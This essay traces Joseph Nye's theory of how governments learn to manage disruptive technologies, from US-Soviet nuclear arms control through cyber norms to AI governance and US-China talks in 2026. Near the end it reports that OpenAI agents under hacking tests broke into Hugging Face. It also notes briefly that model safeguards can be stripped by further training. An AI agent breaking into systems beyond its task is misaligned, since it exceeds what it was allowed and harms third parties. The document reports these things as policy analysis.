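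Governments learn through people, so it matters which people do the learning. According to Salik, Nye thought one official's insight was not enough unless it became part of an organization's procedures and memory. Frequent staff changes weaken that memory, and new leaders then have to relearn the same things. An election, a coup or a new generation can also change policy by bringing in people who had already learned something different. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994) cites an example from the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov reportedly concluded that his troops had to leave but that he could not overcome the political obstacles to a withdrawal. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was able to order it.

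People can also learn the wrong thing. Nye believed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrongly concluded from Kennedy's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 that Kennedy was weak, and that this misjudgment led to the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

### What the two sides came to believe

The first attempt at common rules came in June 1946, seventeen years before the hotline, and it failed. The American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviets, who had no bomb yet, rejected the plan as a ploy to preserve the American monopoly. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* describes the usual deadlock between the two governments, in which the Americans wanted inspection before disarmament and the Soviets wanted the reverse.

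| Date | Agreement | What the two governments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline | A direct communications link for use in a crisis |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water |
| July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | No help to other states in getting nuclear weapons |
| September 1971 | Accident measures agreement | Immediate warning of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon |
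| May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Rules for warships and naval aircraft that meet at sea |
| May 1972 | SALT I | Tight limits on missile defenses and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles |
| November 1985 | Reagan-Gorbachev statement | "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" |

Nye divided the history into five areas: destructive power, control of the weapons, proliferation, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's deterrent forces.

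The two sides agreed most about destructive power. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device in 1953. Such weapons can be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In a passage Nye quotes, Khrushchev recalled that he could not sleep for several days after he became party leader and learned the facts. He slept again once he was convinced that the Soviets could never use these weapons, though he still wanted to be prepared. Winston Churchill came to a similar view, saying in 1955 that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror".

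They reached these beliefs separately, and unwritten rules followed. The superpowers did not fight each other directly, did not use nuclear weapons, kept talking during crises and largely respected each other's half of Europe. Reagan and Gorbachev did not put the central belief into a joint statement until 1985, more than thirty years after Khrushchev's sleepless nights. Fear of retaliation may not fully explain the origin of the norm against nuclear use. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nye cited, thought early American restraint might owe more to officials' moral scruples and concern for public opinion.

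Each government had trouble controlling its own nuclear weapons before control became a subject for diplomacy. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers, told a civilian adviser that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. When the adviser objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, "I don't care. It's my policy." Both governments also had false alarms and accidents, and each concluded that a war might start without either wanting it.

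The Cuban missile crisis made this danger urgent. In October 1962 the Americans discovered that the Soviets were installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. After thirteen days Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Messages between the two men had taken hours to arrive, and the hotline followed eight months later. Agreements on accidents and naval incidents took longer, but the two sides had little to dispute, since neither could gain much from an accidental war or a collision at sea.

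The two sides had made formal agreements before the test ban, although Nye later called it the first. Both governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent, in 1959, and they agreed to set up the hotline a few weeks before the test ban. The test ban did connect several areas: in the 1987 interview from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Nye said that Kennedy and Khrushchev had both justified it partly as a way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

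Both superpowers at first exported nuclear technology. President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program offered other countries civilian reactors if they promised to use them peacefully, and the Soviets helped China, which tested a bomb in 1964. Both governments gradually decided that they could not count on recipients to keep using such exports peacefully. The Soviets especially wanted to keep the bomb out of West German hands. The two sides negotiated the NPT during the Vietnam War and continued to cooperate in the 1970s on the supplier guidelines and South Africa's test site. In 1985 Gorbachev publicly praised the "non-proliferation regime", using the same term as Western scholars.

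Agreement on the arms race took longer. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson's officials urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defenses, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defenses. Kosygin answered that defending one's people was moral. Five years later his government signed a treaty that allowed each side only two defended sites. Some of the learning seems to have come after negotiations began. Soviet officers complained early in the talks that the Americans were discussing military secrets in front of Soviet civilians, and Nye thought these discussions widened the debate within the Soviet government. But SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides went on to add thousands.

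The two sides agreed least about the forces that deterrence requires. Both came to want weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, but they disagreed, and Americans disagreed among themselves, about whether they needed anything more. Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the Cuban crisis had shown that they didn't, because a few Soviet bombs had deterred the United States despite its much larger arsenal. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) contrast Kennedy's judgment during the crisis with the decades of American strategy that followed. In 1979 Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, warned that American nuclear weakness would make the Soviets take far greater risks. Nye wrote that the opposite happened. That is true of Soviet conduct toward the United States, but Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that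 December.

Some scholars doubt that governments ever fully accepted the lesson. According to d'Ambruoso's *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (2021), they see the idea that nuclear weapons transformed international politics as a recommendation by academics that poorly explains what leaders did.

### Could incentives explain the rules?

Game theory offers an explanation in which nobody's goals change. Suppose that each government decides every year whether to keep an arms agreement or cheat on it, with these payoffs (the American one first):

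| | Soviets keep the agreement | Soviets cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Americans keep it** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Americans cheat** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although they could have had 3 by cooperating.

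The result can change if the game goes on indefinitely. Suppose each side keeps the agreement until the other cheats, then cheats forever in retaliation. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. A cheater gains 2 immediately, by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. The later losses are worth 2 × (*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …), or 2*w* ÷ (1 − *w*). They equal the gain of 2 when *w* is one half, so the agreement holds if each government values the next round at least half as much as the present one. For example, the later losses are worth 1.33 at a weight of 0.4, which is less than the gain from cheating, and 18 at a weight of 0.9, which is far more.

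New weapons can change this threshold. Suppose a hydrogen-bomb arms race lowers the payoff when both cheat from 1 to −5, and the payoff for keeping an agreement that the other side breaks from 0 to −6. Once both sides are cheating, neither gains by going back to the agreement alone. The first cheater therefore loses 8 instead of 2 in each later round, and the agreement holds at any weight of 0.2 or more. Leaders with the same goals and patience would then keep agreements they would once have broken. Spy satellites, which both countries had by 1962, had a similar effect because they made cheating easier to detect.

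Nye knew this argument. He counted a state's response to changed incentives as one form of learning, Salik reports, and in 2011 he added that repeated interaction can teach rivals the value of cooperation. But if every response to a new incentive counts as learning, the concept adds little to realism. Robert Jervis, who wrote an early study of security regimes, thought that even the cooperation of the 1970s followed immediate self-interest so closely that there was no need to call it a regime. Nye's argument is strongest where a government redefined its interests, but such cases are much harder to demonstrate.

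Kosygin's reversal on missile defense has two possible explanations. The Soviets may have come to accept the American argument that defenses speed up an arms race. But the US Senate had also narrowly approved a defense system in 1969, and the Soviets had reason to fear that the Americans would build a better one than theirs. Either motive would have led them to sign the 1972 treaty, so their signature alone doesn't show that they had accepted the American argument.

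### Proving that anyone learned

Levy reserves the word "learning" for a change in beliefs that results from interpreting experience. He calls a response to new circumstances without such a change "structural adjustment". To apply this distinction, a historian has to find out what leaders believed, and their speeches are unreliable evidence because politicians often cite the lessons of history to support a policy they already want. Scholars also use "learning" in different senses, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguished five in studies of foreign policy, some of them incompatible.

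Khrushchev's change of course after Cuba is among the best candidates for real learning. In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Weil (2011) compared Khrushchev's conduct in each year from 1955 to 1963 with explanations based on the nuclear balance, the Soviet quarrel with China, domestic politics and three theories of learning. Weil concluded that learning was most likely after a "formative event" such as the Cuban crisis. However, Weil had to infer Khrushchev's beliefs largely from his behavior, which Weil classified as coercive or accommodating. Weil also noted that Soviet negotiators were already accommodating in the test-ban talks while Khrushchev was threatening the West over Berlin.

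Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, found that before the Cuban missile crisis, protests against radioactive fallout had led Eisenhower's administration to prioritize a halt in nuclear testing. The crisis therefore probably hastened a treaty that both governments were already seeking.

Evidence about Soviet beliefs was especially thin in 1987. Nye relied partly on conversations with Soviet academics in Moscow and on a defector's memoirs. He acknowledged that others read the record differently, citing William Odom, an American general who studied the Soviet military, and the strategist Colin Gray, who was skeptical about Soviet learning in general. Gray thought a country's approach to nuclear strategy grew out of its history and culture, so Americans should not expect the Soviets to adopt American ideas about deterrence.

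Soviet military writing gave the skeptics some support. In 1965 the Soviet general Nikolai Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion to think that nuclear war could still serve political ends. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". The exchange shows that at least some Soviet officers had changed their view of nuclear war, but not which view guided those who planned for it. Nye's case is stronger for the hotline and the NPT, where Soviet conduct matched the stated beliefs, than for the design of nuclear forces.

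Knopf added a distinction between factual learning, which is knowing what nuclear weapons do, and inferential learning, which is drawing conclusions for policy. He used it against Waltz's argument that the weapons make leaders cautious almost automatically. People who know the same facts can conclude that the weapons should be abolished, that both sides need stable deterrence, or that their own side needs superiority. Knopf therefore thought peace depends on rivals drawing similar conclusions.

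India and Pakistan did not build such rules after their standoff in 2001–2002, when both mobilized their armies following a terrorist attack on India's parliament. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, report that India concluded its mobilization had forced Pakistan to change its policies, while Pakistan concluded that its own mobilization and nuclear weapons had deterred India. These conclusions could encourage both governments to take more risks in the next crisis. Khan and Jacobs also found that American intervention had defused almost all of the two countries' crises, which gave them less reason to work out their own rules.

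### What remains of the rules in 2026

Many of the written rules have not outlasted the people who made them, which suggests that governments did not learn for good. The United States left the missile-defense treaty in 2002. In 2019 it left a 1987 treaty that had eliminated a class of missiles, after accusing Russia of cheating. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

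This may be the loss of memory that Nye described, since few officials who lived through the Cuban crisis are still alive. Knopf warned in 2018 that the words and actions of Vladimir Putin, Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump were eroding the nuclear order. But incentives have also changed, because China is building up its arsenal and an agreement between two countries benefits each of them less when a third is free to build more weapons. Neither the signing of a treaty nor its end proves that governments have learned or forgotten something.

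The NPT has lasted longer. Nye said in 1987 that support for the treaty would be hard to maintain if the superpowers did nothing to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons. But he also thought other states had a practical reason to stay in, which was to keep inspectors in their neighbors' nuclear plants. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. At the start of 2026 nearly every state belonged to it, although India, Pakistan and Israel had never joined and North Korea had announced its withdrawal in 2003. The members have had more trouble agreeing on what to do next, and their review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without a common document.

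The war in Ukraine has been the hardest recent test of the unwritten rules. In January 2022 Russia joined the United States, China, Britain and France in repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later it invaded Ukraine, and Putin threatened countries that might interfere. Perkovich (2026) writes in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* that nuclear risk became more salient that autumn, when Russian forces faced a devastating defeat around Kherson, than at any time since the Cuban crisis. Russia lost the city without using a nuclear weapon, and the United States armed Ukraine but kept its own troops out of the fighting.

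## From cyber security to AI, 2011–2026

By 2011 about two billion people used the internet, and the United States still had no adequate strategy for protecting it. Nye thought strategists understood cyberattacks about as well as their predecessors had understood nuclear weapons in 1950. His *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security* compared how governments learn to live with a disruptive technology, but did not claim that computer code resembles a nuclear weapon.

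### Lessons for cyber security

Early strategies often fail because the technology keeps changing. In the 1940s American planners assumed that atomic bombs would stay too scarce to waste on anything but cities. The hydrogen bomb then made destructive power almost unlimited, and warheads small enough for long-range missiles cut response times to less than an hour. Nye compared this to the spread of the Web in the 1990s. A small community of people who knew each other had designed the internet with little attention to security, and within a few years economies depended on it. He advised governments to assume that some attacks would succeed and to build systems that could fail gradually and recover.

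Nuclear planners also had very little evidence. The Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven once told a general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Cyber strategists had more, since they could study attacks by criminals and spies every day, but nobody had yet seen two states fight a full cyber war.

Civilian industry had made nuclear technology harder to control, as Nye found in office. Congress and the president had set up bodies to keep the technology in civilian hands, but these came to put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it. Nye expected industry to complicate cyber security even more, because companies own most of the internet and 90 percent of military phone and internet traffic runs over civilian networks. Price competition limits what companies will spend on security, and they may hide break-ins that would hurt their share price. As a result, the government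 has poor data and the country gets less protection than it needs.

Nye also warned that learning is uneven. Soldiers and civilians in the same government draw different lessons, and rivals may cooperate on one subject while they quarrel over another. Governments often learn faster from a crisis than from study, as they did from the Cuban missile crisis. But a cyberattack would leave almost no time to think. Leaders could expect about thirty minutes' warning of a nuclear attack, whereas Nye put the time for disarming hostile code at 300 milliseconds. A computer would have to respond by itself, so officials would have to set its rules beforehand.

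Nye advised diplomats to begin with threats from third parties, such as criminals and terrorists, because the superpowers had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons before they limited their own. This lesson has less historical support than the others. The hotline, which dealt with a danger between the superpowers themselves, came five years before the NPT. Cyber diplomacy did not quite follow the pattern either. In a May 2015 column, Nye (2015) expected agreements on espionage to take longer than those on other subjects. Later that year, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to limit hacking for commercial secrets, a dispute between their own countries. The deal better fits another of Nye's 2011 suggestions, that repeated retaliation might lead rivals to accept some limits on spying.

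### Where the comparison broke down

Nye acknowledged large differences between nuclear and cyber weapons from the start. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but hostile code can sit unnoticed in a power grid for a long time. Cyber attackers can do damage in small doses, and a criminal can cheaply rent a network of hijacked computers, while nuclear material remains very hard to get. Nye cited the analyst Martin Libicki, who thought losing computer networks might return the economy to the 1990s, whereas a major nuclear war could return it to the Stone Age.

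Nye (2017) went further in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, calling the analogy with nuclear deterrence misleading. The United States tries to prevent every nuclear attack, but it can only hope to reduce cyberattacks, much as police reduce crime. The Pentagon alone reported more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day. It can also be hard to know whom to punish. Many people blamed Russia for a huge theft of customer data from JPMorgan Chase until American prosecutors identified a criminal gang. Nye still thought governments could deter some attacks through better defenses, punishment by other means, economic ties that would make an attack hurt the attacker too, and taboos.

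Those taboos would have to protect targets, because governments cannot ban the weapons. Nye (2017) explained in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* that whether a program is a weapon depends on its user's intent. In July 2015, a group of UN experts that included a Russian proposed limits on attacks against civilian targets. That December, a cyberattack that many governments and analysts blamed on Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainians. Nye argued in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, for Foreign Affairs, that a violation can weaken a norm without making it irrelevant, since other states can still hold the violator to it. But he had noted in 2017 that nobody raised the Ukrainian attack as a possible breach of the new rules.

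### The twenty-year estimate

Nye's optimism depended partly on an estimate of how long such learning takes. He often wrote that states had needed about two decades to reach their first nuclear agreements. In an interview for CyberWire's *Establishing international norms in cyberspace*, he generalized this, saying that states take "about twenty years" to adjust to a disruptive technology.

The rule comes from one case, and Nye changed the date from which he counted. In 2011 he counted from the invention of the Web and suggested that cyber security might be nearing the stage at which nuclear cooperation had begun. Nye (2017) counted from the late 1990s and concluded that the world was at about the same stage. Chemical weapons give a different figure, since only ten years separated the first large gas attack in 1915 from the Geneva Protocol, which banned their use in war. The rule also measures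 the time to a first agreement rather than to safety, and the superpowers came close to nuclear war seventeen years into the nuclear age.

### What Nye wrote about AI

In *Our AI Odyssey*, Nye (2021) reviewed a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. He pointed out that nuclear weapons are "large, visible, clunky, and countable". Inspectors would have more trouble checking swarms of AI-guided drones, and even more checking the algorithms that guide them. He doubted that governments could restrain AI in general, because it is so useful to civilians. But he thought they might limit weapons that choose their own targets, and he wanted no automation near nuclear weapons. He called human-level AI a "bogeyman" and thought existing AI already caused enough problems. He complained that the book had too little on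 how people could control AI.

Nye wrote his 2024 column after a summer meeting on AI held by the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of former officials, academics, journalists and business people that he co-chaired. In the version that Arab News published as *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*, he called biological attack one of the most frightening dangers. He quoted a study by the research organization RAND, which found that recreating a virus similar to smallpox can cost as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine can cost over $1 billion. He also worried about autonomous weapons, programming errors and AI that weakens computer security. He mentioned the fear that AI much smarter than people would control them, and he no longer called it a bogeyman.

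Nye discussed the nuclear precedents in one short paragraph of the column. He mentioned the NPT, which had 191 members, the inspections of civilian nuclear programs, and the 1978 agreement among exporters, which he had helped to negotiate. He concluded only that such a precedent "suggests some paths for AI", despite obvious differences between the technologies, and did not say what the paths were. He proposed no AI treaty or inspectorate, and he reported little optimism at the meeting about AI arms control. He mainly concluded that governments had to move faster. His complaint about Kissinger's book could also be made about this column.

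That autumn Nye wrote about American foreign policy, Ukraine and campus protests, according to Project Syndicate's list of his columns. His final column, *The Future of American Soft Power* (2025), returned to soft power, the idea that made him famous.

Some websites credit him with much more. Orange Pill Wiki's *The Non-Proliferation Analogy* attributes to Nye a full model for governing AI, in which countries join an NPT-like system because they consider it legitimate and benefit from it. In his column, Nye mentions neither legitimacy nor soft power. On the same site, You On AI's *Joseph Nye* describes the site's book on him as an AI simulation that he neither wrote nor endorsed. The wiki entry also wrongly counts nine countries as having got nuclear weapons despite the NPT, when five of them had tested a weapon before the treaty existed.

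### How closely AI resembles nuclear technology

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but an AI model is harder to track because it is a file that its owner can copy. The nearest equivalent to plutonium is the advanced chips needed to train large models. McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that governments could track these chips much as they track weapons-grade material. Although it rejects the nuclear comparison, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) acknowledges that one Taiwanese company dominates production of the best chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly moved many advanced chips into China, competitors may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

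These are good reasons to expect chip controls to weaken with time, but the controls still have some value. Nuclear controls also let some technology through, and Nye defended his policy toward Pakistan largely by arguing that it gained time.

The nuclear comparison is much weaker once someone has trained a model, since a customer can copy a model but not plutonium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that anyone can download many models just one generation behind the best, and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training a model further on dangerous data.

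Ownership differs almost as much. Governments own all nuclear weapons, but Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced only two. Each government would therefore have to control its own companies before an AI treaty could work. Nye's experience with the American nuclear industry, which was far smaller and less profitable than the AI industry, suggests that this would be hard.

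Klyman and Piliero also argue that a sharp line separates peaceful from military nuclear work, and they include reprocessing among the steps with no peaceful purpose. But reprocessing can have a peaceful purpose, as in the dispute over Tokai-mura, where Japan wanted plutonium for fuel. Still, a country can have nuclear power without reprocessing, and nuclear power provides less than 10 percent of the world's energy. An AI model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, so governments would have to give up far more to restrict AI than they gave up by restricting plutonium.

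Misuse of AI can also be as hard to see as a cyberattack, which affects how much governments fear it. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) traces nuclear rules to deep fear of a known and measurable danger, which Hiroshima and Nagasaki had demonstrated. But fear alone did not produce the rules, since the Soviets rejected the Baruch plan less than a year after Hiroshima. Early failures to agree on AI therefore do not show that agreement is impossible. Still, the later nuclear agreements did depend on fear, and Nye did not explain what would replace it for AI.

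AI Frontiers also argues that an AI treaty would have no obvious threshold to forbid, because AI adds to a country's power gradually, while even one crude bomb changes its position in the world. The commentary allows that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting lead, but in 2025 it described that idea as ambiguous and unproven. If superintelligence did give such a lead, the case against nuclear models would be weaker, though software would still spread more easily than plutonium.

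Critics and defenders of the nuclear analogy disagree less about what to do than about the analogy itself. Klyman and Piliero want rules for conduct, such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained how the American and Soviet navies behaved without limiting their ships. They suggest that governments could warn each other of dangerous AI incidents and share safety technology, as the Americans once shared electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviets. Nye had similarly proposed protecting targets in cyberspace instead of banning code. McNamara, who defends a limited use of nuclear lessons, adds that one power could take a safety step alone and keep pressing the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to try. But it trails the United States and China in AI, so they could ignore it with little risk.

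### Testing Nye's claims against 2026

Nye never applied his ideas to the events of 2026, and the test here is not his own. His twenty-year estimate could start in 2012, when a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the current boom, or in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The later date is closer to his method, because he dated the cyber problem from mass use of the internet and not from its invention. Twenty years then end in 2032 or 2042. The actual intervals after Hiroshima give a range of dates:

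| US-Soviet step | Years after 1945 | Counted from 2012 | Counted from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | 18 | 2030 | 2040 |
| NPT, 1968 | 23 | 2035 | 2045 |
| SALT I, 1972 | 27 | 2039 | 2049 |

AI may change the world sooner than that. In his 2024 column for Arab News, Nye reported that estimates of when AI might become much smarter than people ranged from a few years to a few decades. The shortest of these periods would end before the first date in the table. If the estimates are roughly right, governments need to learn faster about AI than they did about nuclear weapons.

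A crisis might speed them up. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The signers may have learned from the break-ins, but the timing does not prove it, because a company that fears lawsuits or regulation has reason to sign regardless of what it believes about the danger. The accord's commitments are also voluntary.

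Trump himself showed little sign that he had changed his view. When Xi visited the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Their officials had nonetheless just discussed AI during trade consultations, China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House had said the two leaders agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

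China's account of the meeting also called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026). This resembles Nye's advice to start with third parties. The incident channel is more like the hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, because each government would warn the other about its own models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

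The Business Times also reported that Xi called at the summit for AI to be kept under human control. His call suggests that China's leaders see some danger in the technology, but a leader's public statements are weak evidence of what he believes, and Xi also has reason to favor limits on AI because China trails the United States in it.

The two governments therefore share some concern about accidents and have agreed to build a way to report them, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may develop or use. This is less than a security regime in Nye's sense. The agreement came only four years after ChatGPT, whereas the hotline came eighteen years after Hiroshima. But the superpowers took another nine years to limit their long-range missiles, and if the shorter estimates for AI are right, there is little time for a delay that long.
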